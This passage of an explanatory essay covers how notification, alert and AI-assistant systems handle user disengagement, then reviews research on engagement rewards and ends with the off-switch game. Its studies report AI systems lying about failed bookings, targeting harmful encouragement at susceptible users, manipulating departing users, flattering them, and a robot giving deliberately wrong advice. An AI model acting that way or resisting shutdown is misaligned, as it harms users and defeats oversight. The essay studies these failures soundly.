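| Eight years earlier, nine makers | 938 | 51% | 93% |
| 2024, six makers | Nearly 2,400 | 87% | 96% |

The systems changed between the surveys. In the earlier one, the most common type only warned the driver. By 2024, 99% of the cars had a system that could also steer the car gently back towards the lane, although 11% of all the cars had only the warning turned on. Four of the six makers now mainly used vibration in the seat or steering wheel, or let drivers choose it. Drivers of the other two makes, which still used lights and sounds, had switched the system off far more often.

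The off switch also became harder to reach. Only one model in the earlier survey had it in a settings menu, compared with just over half of the cars in the later survey, and these systems were more often on. Aimee Cox, who led the study, pointed to both changes and thought drivers had also become more accepting of such systems.

Drivers have one less reason to switch the system off when it vibrates instead of beeping. Putting the off switch in a menu also raises the share of systems that are on, but only by making them more trouble to switch off. The survey can't show how much each change contributed, because a driver who dislikes the warnings but has never found the menu still counts as a user.

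The survey of speed warnings found an even larger difference between types of alert. Visual warnings were on in 71% of cars and audible ones in 14%. Some cars may have left the factory with the sound off, so we can't conclude that the other 86% of drivers switched it off. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, studied systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts, so a system may be off because the driver switched it off or because it left the factory that way.

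Drivers may not notice a warning that they leave on, and IIHS cautions that visual warnings are easy to miss. If drivers notice every audible warning, the sound reaches 14% of drivers. The visual warning reaches more than that if drivers notice it more than one time in five. This calculation doesn't account for which drivers each warning reaches. Drivers who keep the sound on may be careful drivers who seldom speed, and IIHS found that they more often set it to start at a higher speed.

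The European Union now requires new vehicles to have speed assistance with at least a visual alert and a sound or vibration. IIHS suggests that carmakers could also have such systems switch back on at each start, even if the driver had turned them off. Like the timed off switch described earlier, this limits the loss when an irritating warning leads a driver to turn the system off, because it stays off for only one trip. However, drivers with a good reason to turn it off must do so on every trip, and may come to do it automatically, much as the Alabama physicians dismissed their alerts.

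There is some evidence of how much benefit drivers lose when they switch a warning system off. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* reports 11% fewer relevant crashes in cars with lane departure warning, a smaller benefit than earlier studies had found. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS estimated that the benefit would have matched those studies if drivers had kept the system on all the time. Her estimate depends on an assumption about how much the drivers who switched it off would have benefited. Keeping a warning on also doesn't help every driver, since 34% of the drivers in another sample of 631 lane-drift crashes were physically incapacitated.

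### Phone notifications

*Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why optimizing only for immediate results fails at Twitter. There is always some chance that a user will open a notification, so an app with this objective should send every one it can. But too many notifications could teach people to ignore or block them.

The researchers built a planner that maximised the discounted number of notifications a user would open. It tracked the user's streak, which is how many notifications in a row the user had just opened or ignored. Users were more likely than usual to open the next notification after a run of opened ones, and less likely after a run of ignored ones. The streak is somewhat like the engagement state in Steyvers and Mayer's model, except that the company can observe it.

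Streaks don't necessarily cause this difference. Someone who opens everything at weekends and nothing on weekdays would show the same pattern whatever Twitter sent. The researchers therefore multiplied the effect by κ, the fraction they assumed was causal, and tried several values. At κ = 0, today's notification has no effect on later ones and the planner sends everything. At higher values, the planner sends a notification only if the predicted chance of opening exceeds a threshold that depends on the user's streak and which of six types the user belongs to.

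Twitter tested these policies on real users for 33 days. The comparison group had an existing system with fixed thresholds for each type of user. Every difference in the table is statistically significant.

| Policy | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, usual daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Send everything, limit raised by two | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |
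| Planner, κ = 0.2, limit raised by two | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Planner, κ = 0.4, usual limit | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
| Planner, κ = 0.6, limit raised by one | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% |

O'Brien and colleagues favour the planner with κ = 0.2, which sent fewer notifications and still gained users. But a company that looked only at daily users would have chosen to send everything with the higher limit. The changes in volume and open rate for the first policy imply that it sent 16.8% more notifications, but that users opened only about 2.8% more.

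Planning was meant mainly to keep users from switching notifications off, but the experiment could not confirm this risk. The share of users with notifications enabled changed by no more than 0.1% under any policy, and none of the changes was significant. Few people change this setting in 33 days, so even a large company may be unable to measure the risk in a test of this length.

Another Twitter system put an explicit price on losing the user. Twitter's *A hybrid approach to personalize notification volume* (2022) describes how it chose a daily maximum c for each user by maximising

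expected logins + α × probability that notifications are still enabled

Both terms depend on c, and Twitter predicted them over two months. The weight α determines how many logins Twitter would give up to keep a user reachable. Suppose a maximum of two notifications a day leads to 30 logins and a 99% chance that the user keeps notifications on, while a maximum of five leads to 32 logins and a 95% chance. The higher maximum gains two logins and loses four percentage points, so it is better only if α is below 50. Here α plays the same role as V in the switch-off rule because it represents the value of use beyond the two months. But Twitter measured that value in logins, which may or may not benefit the user.

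Twitter reported 0.62% more daily users on iPhones and 0.39% more on Android phones, with no significant fall in the number who kept notifications on. The personal predictions had too little data on people who rarely used the app, and the company got better results for them by testing several limits on whole groups.

At Pinterest, the harm of over-sending was easier to describe than to put in the formula. Zhao, in *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest*, a recorded talk, warned that users who get too many messages unsubscribe or delete the app. Yet a simple score he described for the value of a notification was

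(1 − probability that the user visits anyway) × probability that the user clicks

This score has the same form as the gain from advice in Steyvers and Mayer's model, and a notification to someone who would have visited anyway is redundant. Suppose one user visits unprompted on 90% of days and clicks 30% of notifications, while another visits on 30% of days and clicks 15%. Their scores are 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105, so the second user should get the notification despite being less likely to click it. The formula does not account for the risk that a user later unsubscribes.

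Pinterest replaced this score with a model that predicted a chosen target, such as daily use, for each possible number of notifications. Zhao reported that phone notifications fell by 5%, the click rate rose by 17%, and daily users rose by around 2%.

Instagram also reduced the number of notifications it sends. Its owner, Meta (2022), described sending notifications mainly where they would change what the user did, and reported sending far fewer with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later change that penalised repetitive notifications, which lowered daily volume and raised the click rate.

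A higher click rate is weak evidence that users pay more attention. If a user clicks two of an app's ten notifications, and the app then stops sending four that the user would have ignored, the click rate rises from 20% to 33% even though the user behaves as before. Stronger evidence would be that users click more of the notifications that the app would have sent with or without the change.

### Why a short test can have the opposite result from a long one

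*Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post, quotes data analysts at Facebook who sent some users only a few notifications in a year-long experiment. Those users visited less at first, but their use gradually recovered, and after a year they used Facebook more than people who received the usual number. The analysts concluded that users take a long time to change their habits.

Two-week experiments can easily produce the opposite result. In the Engaging News Project's *Mobile News Notifications*, researchers asked people to install a news app either with or without notifications. After about two weeks, 27% of the notification group and 12% of the other group used the app at least daily.

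An example with invented numbers shows how both results could be correct. Suppose 100 users make 80 visits a day, 60 unprompted and 20 in response to notifications. The company then cuts notifications, and prompted visits fall at once to 8. Unprompted visits rise from 60 towards 76, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each month.

| Time since the cut | Unprompted visits | Prompted visits | Total | Change |
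|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 8 | 68.0 | −12.0 |
| 1 month | 63.2 | 8 | 71.2 | −8.8 |
| 6 months | 71.8 | 8 | 79.8 | −0.2 |
| 12 months | 74.9 | 8 | 82.9 | +2.9 |

The company would abandon the cut after a one-month test but keep it after a one-year test. The short test counts all of the immediate loss but only the start of the gradual gain. Even after a year, the company in this example has had fewer total visits than it would have had without the cut, and it takes about a year and a half to make up the loss. A manager with quarterly targets might therefore reject the cut even if they believed every figure in the table.

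The Facebook experiment is the best field evidence here that restraint can increase later use, because the company randomly varied the number of notifications for long enough to see the reversal. However, the experiment measured retention. The analysts also recommended sending the notifications that users were predicted to rate most highly in a survey, and wrote that fewer interruptions increased satisfaction. Survey ratings and satisfaction are closer to measures of benefit than retention is, though people can be satisfied with an app that takes up more of their time than they intended.

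### Code suggestions

The code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trained the model behind this feature to make no suggestion when the programmer would probably reject it. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day.

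In an older approach, the model produces a suggestion and a separate filter determines whether it is shown. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used such a filter, according to an outside analysis from 2022 that Jackson and colleagues cite. The filter drew on 11 pieces of information, including whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Like Twitter's streaks, the response to the previous suggestion is a rough sign of how receptive the person is.

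Cursor instead built silence into the model's own reward. In the simplified version that the company published, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%, which is Horvitz's threshold C / (B + C) with B at 0.75 and C at 0.25. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

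During training, the model varies what it does, and each update makes rewarded choices more likely. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version to users, collects their responses and trains again. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

The company reports that its new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes yield about 1% more accepted suggestions, so the main gain was fewer interruptions. If programmers accepted 30% of suggestions before (an invented figure), the changes per 100 original suggestions would be as follows.

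| | Shown | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| New model | 79 | 30 | 49 |

Programmers would still see every suggestion they wanted, and 30% fewer of those they rejected. The comparison doesn't establish that they also began to read the remaining suggestions more carefully. Like Noti and Chen's advice policy, the published reward makes the model intervene less often but doesn't account for the user's later attention.

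A model that learns from which suggestions programmers accept can also learn the wrong preferences. A programmer who has stopped reading suggestions rejects good ones along with bad ones, and the model may learn that the good ones were unwanted. Programmers may also accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new Copilot model and 20% more characters that programmers accepted and kept. The second figure is more informative, although people can keep code that contains mistakes.

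### Annoyance, poor advice and justified refusal

People refuse an assistant's help because it annoys them, because its advice is bad, or because they have a good reason in that case. These causes need different remedies but can produce identical records. Suppose two hospitals each have 10,000 alerts a year, and doctors override 98% of them. In the first, 200 alerts matter, and the doctors accept exactly those. In the second, 2,000 matter, and the doctors accept 200 at random, about 40 of which matter. Doctors at the first hospital get too many useless alerts but miss none that matter, while doctors at the second miss about 1,960 that do.

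*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care, since a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because doing so is a sound clinical decision. Asking clinicians for their reasons helps only if they answer truthfully. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), clinicians overrode 59.6% of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The reason they gave most often was that they would repeat the measurement, which is often sensible. But this was one of the alert's preset answers, and the Alabama physicians admitted to choosing such answers without thinking.

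Complaints are also a poor measure of disuse, because a system that staff don't rely on can look successful in a survey of annoyance. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported no fatigue because the alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them.

Annoyance is the easiest cause to isolate, because a designer can change the form of a warning without changing its content. The car surveys come close to this comparison, since vibration and sound can both warn a driver that the car is leaving its lane, but they cover different makes of car that have different buyers. A carmaker could settle the question by assigning the type of alert at random.

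Bad advice and justified refusal are harder to tell apart, because both depend on whether the advice was right for that person at that moment. It helps to check whether refusals vary with facts that ought to matter. Clinicians accepted the painkiller alert far less often for patients who had taken such drugs before, whereas the Alabama prescribers overrode allergy alerts almost equally often whatever the patient's history. The Alabama result suggests habit, but it would also appear if nearly every alert were useless for some other reason. Reviewing a sample of patients' charts could show which explanation is right.

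These records don't show what people would have done without the assistant, so they can't show which advice was redundant. Before a new alert starts interrupting doctors, a hospital could check for redundancy by running the software silently for a few weeks and recording when the alert would have appeared and what the doctor did. If doctors already chose correctly in 95% of those cases, the alert could improve their decisions in at most 5% of them.

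## What happens when systems are rewarded for keeping their users

Usage logs show much more reliably whether people came back than whether a product helped them. A company can therefore reward a system for return visits, long conversations or approving clicks more easily than for helping people. The departure models described earlier reward systems this way, by counting the clicks or likes a system collects before its user leaves. Simulations, experiments and audits of real products show some ways such rewards can increase use without increasing the benefit to users.

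### A recommender whose users can leave

In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) built an artificial news site to see whether a recommender could learn to change people's politics. Each simulated user has a belief between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and the recommender picks articles from seven political categories. An article near the user's belief pulls her towards it, while an article more than one unit away pushes her in the opposite direction. These effects grow as she clicks on more articles.

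Users mostly click on articles close to their own views. A user's satisfaction rises when she clicks on an article and falls when she ignores one. Once it drops below a threshold, she may leave for good. When the site chose articles at random, every user had left after about 80 recommendations.

Sparr's standard reward gave a recommender one point for each click and took one away when a user left. One other recommender earned points only for clicks on extreme articles, and another only for clicks on moderate ones. Sparr tested each recommender on the same 1,000 users.

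| Recommender | Articles clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17% | 100% |
| Fixed rule: sample, then repeat the most-clicked category | 61% | 20% |
| Trained, points for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Trained, points for extreme articles only | 59% | 18% |
| Trained, points for moderate articles only | 51% | 23% |

The recommender with the standard reward lost the fewest users and changed their beliefs little on average, although those beliefs clustered around two points, one on the left and one on the right. The recommender rewarded only for extreme articles shifted beliefs much more. It served mildly partisan articles until users were engaged and then moved to extreme ones, and most beliefs ended up near the two ends of the scale.

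In this simulation, penalising the recommender when users left was not enough to produce strong manipulation. One likely reason is that the site always had articles to match a user's existing views, so the recommender gained little by changing those views. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions. Sparr describes an earlier simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a recommender did learn to polarise users without any reward for doing so.

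The manipulation would have been hard to detect from retention figures, since the polarising recommender lost 18% of its users and the standard one lost 15%. The explicit penalty for departures was a small part of the incentive to keep users, because rewarding clicks alone already creates a strong one. A user who clicks on 60% of 500 articles earns the recommender 300 points. If she leaves after the first 100 articles, it loses 240 points from future clicks, before any discounting, and only one point from the penalty.

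### A robot that gains from distrust

A planner can also manipulate people when its designers reward neither trust nor continued use. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which prevents injury but takes time. The robot's reward depends only on injuries and time.

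The person follows the recommendation with a probability equal to her trust in the robot. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what she does when she doesn't follow it. In the disuse version, she ignores the robot and relies on an earlier intelligence report. In the reverse-psychology version, she does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

If a person who distrusts the robot does the opposite of what it recommends, her distrust is as useful to the robot as her trust. The robot can lead her to the right action 80% of the time by giving good advice at 80% trust or bad advice at 20% trust. Trust is least useful at 50%, because she is then equally likely to take either action whatever the robot recommends.

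The planner can move trust out of this middle range fastest by lowering it. In the model, trust is the favourable share of all the person's experience with the robot. A failure adds 20 unfavourable units of experience, while a success adds 10 favourable ones. Starting from 50 units of each, a correct recommendation raises trust from 50% to 55%, and a wrong one lowers it to 42%. The planner therefore gives advice it predicts will be wrong, which lowers her trust further and makes her next response easier to exploit.

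The planner didn't do this in the disuse version, because a person gains nothing from bad advice she ignores. This is true of Steyvers and Mayer's user, who decides as she would have alone when she ignores the assistant.

To fix this, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for actions that raise trust. With their settings, the bonus is worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing at the last, while injuries and time at a single site take away between 6 and 110 points. The table shows results for a robot with accurate scans and people who start with 33% trust.

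| Robot's reward | Robot's assumption about a distrustful person | Her actual behaviour | Total cost | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | Does the opposite | Does the opposite | 768 | 22% |
| Task and trust bonus | Does the opposite | Does the opposite | 833 | 35% |
| Task only | Does the opposite | Ignores the robot | 809 | 22% |
| Task and trust bonus | Does the opposite | Ignores the robot | 763 | 35% |
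| Task only | Ignores the robot | Ignores the robot | 711 | 48% |

If people do the opposite of what the robot recommends, the bonus protects their trust but makes mission performance about 8% worse. If they only ignore the robot, the planner loses 98 points by wrongly assuming they will do the opposite, and the bonus recovers about half of that. With people who started at 67% trust, the bonus reduced performance by almost nothing. The bonus stops working near the end of the mission, when the robot has little time left to benefit from trust.

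The repair works because trust in this simulation rises only when the advice proves right, so the bonus in effect rewards accuracy. But a chatbot can also gain trust by agreeing with its user, and the same bonus would then reward agreement.

### Chatbots selected for engagement

Chai Research, whose app offers conversations with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, published an early test of engagement rewards on real users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot based on GPT-J, a 2021 language model that the company had fine-tuned on novels. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message. A smaller model scored them, and the app displayed the one with the highest score.

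The scoring model learned from records of past conversations. One version predicted whether the user would keep chatting, another predicted whether they would accept the reply without pressing a button for a new one, and a third predicted both. For 30 days, the company compared these versions with the same chatbot without scoring, each on a separate group of new users.

| Prediction used to choose replies | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
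|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30 (an invented figure), the best version would have kept 13. Conversation length was also a poor guide to retention. Choosing replies that users accepted barely lengthened conversations, but it improved retention twice as much as choosing replies that kept them chatting.

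Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, requests for new replies, star ratings and retention. Their experiment shows that a simple reward can increase use, but these measures don't show whether users benefited, for example whether a lonely user felt less lonely after a month. The company used the reward only to choose among replies and did not retrain the chatbot on it, so the scoring model could pick only from what the chatbot already tended to write.

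### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the chatbot itself and rewarded it for users' approval instead of retention. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely.

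In one setting, the chatbot tried and failed to book something for the user, such as a flight. The user could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful plans, such as drug use or violence, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. These behaviours emerged within a few rounds.

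The researchers then had only some users in the second setting reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from how they described themselves and treated everyone else properly. An example with invented approval rates shows why training favours this behaviour and why it is hard to notice.

| Chatbot's policy | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from susceptible users (2%) | Average |
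|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Targeting earns the highest reward but raises average approval by only 1.4 points. A company that tracked this average would conclude that its product had improved slightly.

Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead began talking users out of making the booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training.

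All of this happened with a reward that covered only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become noticeably more harmful. Limiting a system to short-term rewards therefore doesn't protect users who immediately approve of a harmful reply. The main uncertainty is whether real people would respond like the simulated ones. The researchers argue only that a minority plausibly would, which is enough for targeting them to increase the reward.

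### Holding on to a user who says goodbye

Companion apps can recognise when a user is about to leave, because many people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other datasets. The share was higher in longer conversations and exceeded half in some of the longest.

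They then tested six popular companion apps, including Chai, Replika and Character.ai. In 1,200 conversations, a language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye. In 37% of cases, the app's reply used one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies appealed to the user's guilt about leaving. Others created suspense, for example by offering to show the user a selfie before they left.

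In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline is low, since most people write little after saying goodbye. If people would otherwise have sent one message for every ten goodbyes (an invented figure), a fourteenfold increase would mean 14 messages for every ten goodbyes.

Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the effect. A user who stays to respond angrily still lengthens the session, so a reward based on session length would count the manipulative reply as a success.

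The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. Coercive or needy language had the largest effect. Rewarding a system for use over several months, rather than for the present session, would therefore discourage the tactics that people resent most. It would do less to discourage a suspenseful hint that keeps people talking without annoying them much. However, De Freitas and colleagues asked people about their intentions and did not observe whether they later left.

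The audit records what the apps wrote but not why. A companion app might have learned to plead with users from an engagement reward, its instructions, or fiction in which characters beg each other to stay.

### Flattery and the wish to return

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or praises its user too readily. Such flattery can attract people without any pressure to stay. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment with a hypothetical chat and one with a live chat. In both, participants rated their likelihood of using a model again for similar questions 13% higher after sycophantic replies. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

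*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study in which 500 participants each talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and then picked one to continue with. Participants picked the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice.

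Extra flattery may add little to an ordinary model's appeal. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants talked with an ordinary model, two sycophantic versions and an "objective" one. The ordinary model did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version in ratings of respect, satisfaction or trust. Participants liked the objective version less than the ordinary model (3.76 versus 4.41 for satisfaction). Yet they exchanged about as many messages with it (3.57 per discussion) as with the most sycophantic version (3.28).

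These results fit together if people notice a lack of warmth more than an excess of it. A company would then lose approval by making its model blunt, but gain little by making an already agreeable model more flattering. All three works measured what people felt, chose or intended shortly after a conversation, so they don't show how often people return over the following weeks.

### Help that leaves people less able

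The opposite failure is an assistant that people use willingly and that helps them every time, but leaves them less able to manage alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension.

In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had a sidebar AI assistant preloaded with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers reduced their pay.

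Participants who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in the control group. They also skipped 20% of these problems, compared with 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants in the assistant group could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the assistant group kept more of its weak participants.

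The second experiment, with 667 people, removed this problem by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, which disappeared when the assistant did. The differences were smaller than in the first experiment.

| Group in the second experiment | Problems solved alone at the end | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 77% | 7% |
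| Assistant, all participants | 71% | 10% |
| Assistant, mainly for direct answers | 65% | 13% |
| Assistant, mainly for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Assistant available but not used | 89% | 7% |

The fall in problems solved, from 77% to 71%, is statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the rise in skipping is not (p = 0.239). The evidence that people lose ability is therefore stronger here than the evidence that they give up sooner. The losses were concentrated among the 61% of participants with the assistant who asked it for direct answers. Participants chose how to use it, so the lower rows may partly reflect differences in motivation. The groups did not differ significantly in the first test.

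The participants had practised for only about 15 minutes, and losing real help may have discouraged them more than losing a sidebar of old solutions. Liu and colleagues propose that people come to expect immediate answers and get less experience working through difficulty.

They did not test whether people who had lost ability would then use AI more. In the chess research mentioned earlier, students used help more and more and learned less, which fits that pattern. Steyvers and Mayer's model treats the user's solo accuracy as fixed, but its equations also produce the pattern if the assistant lowers that accuracy. Under constant perfect advice, long-run engagement equals the user's error rate. The calculation below illustrates this with figures from the second experiment.

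| Accuracy alone | Long-run engagement | Accuracy with constant advice | Gain from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 23% | 82.3% | 5.3 points |
| 71% | 29% | 79.4% | 8.4 points |

The less able user follows more advice and gains more from it, but still makes more mistakes. A company that compared her results with and without the assistant would conclude that its product had become more valuable. To see the harm, it would have to compare her with similar people who had never used the assistant.

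### Language models that step in early

Whether assistance displaces practice depends partly on when it arrives. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had language models act as teachers while another language model, the student, solved 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could wait or send a message, but it could send only one.

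The four models tested as teachers stepped in on 90% of problems, on average after seeing 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems the student would have solved without help. Of the interventions, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one. The interventions did not reliably help the student with new problems that required the same skill.

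Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to act as teachers on a subset of 30 brain teasers. Half of the people watched the reasoning unfold, as the models had.

| On the 30 brain teasers | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average share of the reasoning seen first | 74% | 24% |
| Stepped in when the student would have been right | 37% | 72% |
| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |

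The models behaved differently when the researchers showed them the student's full reasoning and told them whether the final answer was right. They then stepped in on less than 3% of all the problems the student would have solved. So they could hold back when it was clear that help was redundant, but they rarely waited for that to become clear. Waiting would have done little harm, since they could still step in later, with more of the reasoning to show whether the student needed help.

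People given the same information still stepped in on 40% of the problems the student would have solved without help. Sometimes they praised the student or corrected a faulty step that had not affected the answer. Some redundant help may therefore be good teaching, although a simulated student can't show whether encouragement would have kept a real student working.

### Retention rewards and ordinary helpfulness

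Teo and colleagues suggest that current assistants favour immediate success over learning, but they did not vary how the models were trained. Neither Teo's team nor Liu's rewarded a model for keeping its users. A company could therefore remove every retention target and still have an assistant that steps in too early and gives away the answer. Training on whether a person likes the current reply or succeeds at the current task could be enough to produce that behaviour.

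Flattery could also come from either source. People rate agreeable replies highly when they first read them, so approval ratings can reward flattery without any data on return visits. The direct evidence on retention rewards is much narrower. Chai's experiment shows that selecting replies for engagement made real users stay longer, but it did not test for manipulation. Sparr penalised departures and found little manipulation, but in a simulation where manipulation would have brought little reward.

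### What return visits reveal about value

Designers who use retention as a reward can argue that people tend to abandon products that do nothing for them. Chai's results offer some support, since avoiding replies that users wanted to replace did more for retention than prolonging conversations did. Retention therefore responded to at least one sign of dissatisfaction. Pinterest also reports, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), that its count of "successful sessions" correlates with how often people use the service, but this is weak evidence of benefit because the count is itself based on how people engage with the service.

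Return visits can help show which users benefit from a system, but they become much less informative once the system learns to produce them. Suppose half of an app's users benefit from it, and 60% of them return the next month, compared with 20% of the others. A returning user then has a 75% chance of being someone who benefits. Now suppose the company rewards the system for return visits, and it learns tactics that bring back 50% of the users who do not benefit. Total returns rise from 40% to 55%, although nobody benefits more than before, and the chance that a returning user benefits falls to about 55%.

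Companies can't as easily use reminders or suspense to increase unprompted visits. In the year-long Facebook experiment described earlier, people who received few notifications eventually used the service more, and those visits are probably better evidence of its value than visits that follow a notification. But users who can no longer solve a problem alone will also return unprompted. To distinguish them from users who return because they are better off, a company would have to test what both groups can do without the product.

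## Should a system reason about whether it will be switched off?

In models of disengagement, deactivation is a loss, but AI safety researchers mostly treat the off switch as a safeguard. Someone who wants to switch a system off may have noticed a mistake that the system missed, and the system could prolong that mistake by planning to avoid deactivation.

### What a decision to switch off can reveal

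*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that could do something for a person but is unsure whether she would want it. The robot can act at once without letting her stop it, propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Switching off has a value of 0, and the robot's only aim is to do what is best for her.

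The paper covers the general case; this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the robot's action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot waits and the person never makes a mistake, she allows a good action and stops a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 on average.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

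0.6(1 − ε) − 0.4ε = 0.6 − ε

which is more than 0.2 as long as ε is below 0.4. The same numbers also give the average worth of the actions she stops.

| Person's error rate | Value of waiting | Average worth of the actions she stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 10% | 0.50 | −0.71 |
| 20% | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.10 | +0.20 |

At 50%, her decisions are no better than coin tosses, so the actions she stops are no worse on average than the ones she allows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to a robot being struck by lightning, which is no evidence that the robot's plan was bad.

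The last column connects the game to the switch-off rule from the earlier models. The earlier calculation used the same V, the value of the assistant's remaining use, for everyone. But V should be the average for the users who would switch the assistant off, which can be far below the average for all users. If users switched off only assistants that were harming them, V would be negative and switching off would be a gain.

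Real users fall between someone who always judges the system correctly and someone who decides at random. Clinicians' refusals of the painkiller alert gave information about the quality of its advice, whereas the Alabama prescribers' overrides were closer to random. In Steyvers and Mayer's model the advice is never wrong, so a loss of engagement can't be a sign of bad advice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, however confident it is. If the person can make mistakes, the robot's confidence matters. In the example, if the action is good with probability p, and p is above one half, waiting is better than acting only when the person's error rate is below 1 − p. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should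 therefore wait only if the person errs less than 5% of the time.

In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is 95% sure it is right will reason the same way even when it is wrong. Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve this, because it makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

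The game also assumes that the robot is already trying to benefit the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a system is a difficult open problem. An assistant rewarded for return visits does not meet this condition, because its reward falls when a user leaves, even if the user is right to leave.

### When the assistant knows something the user does not

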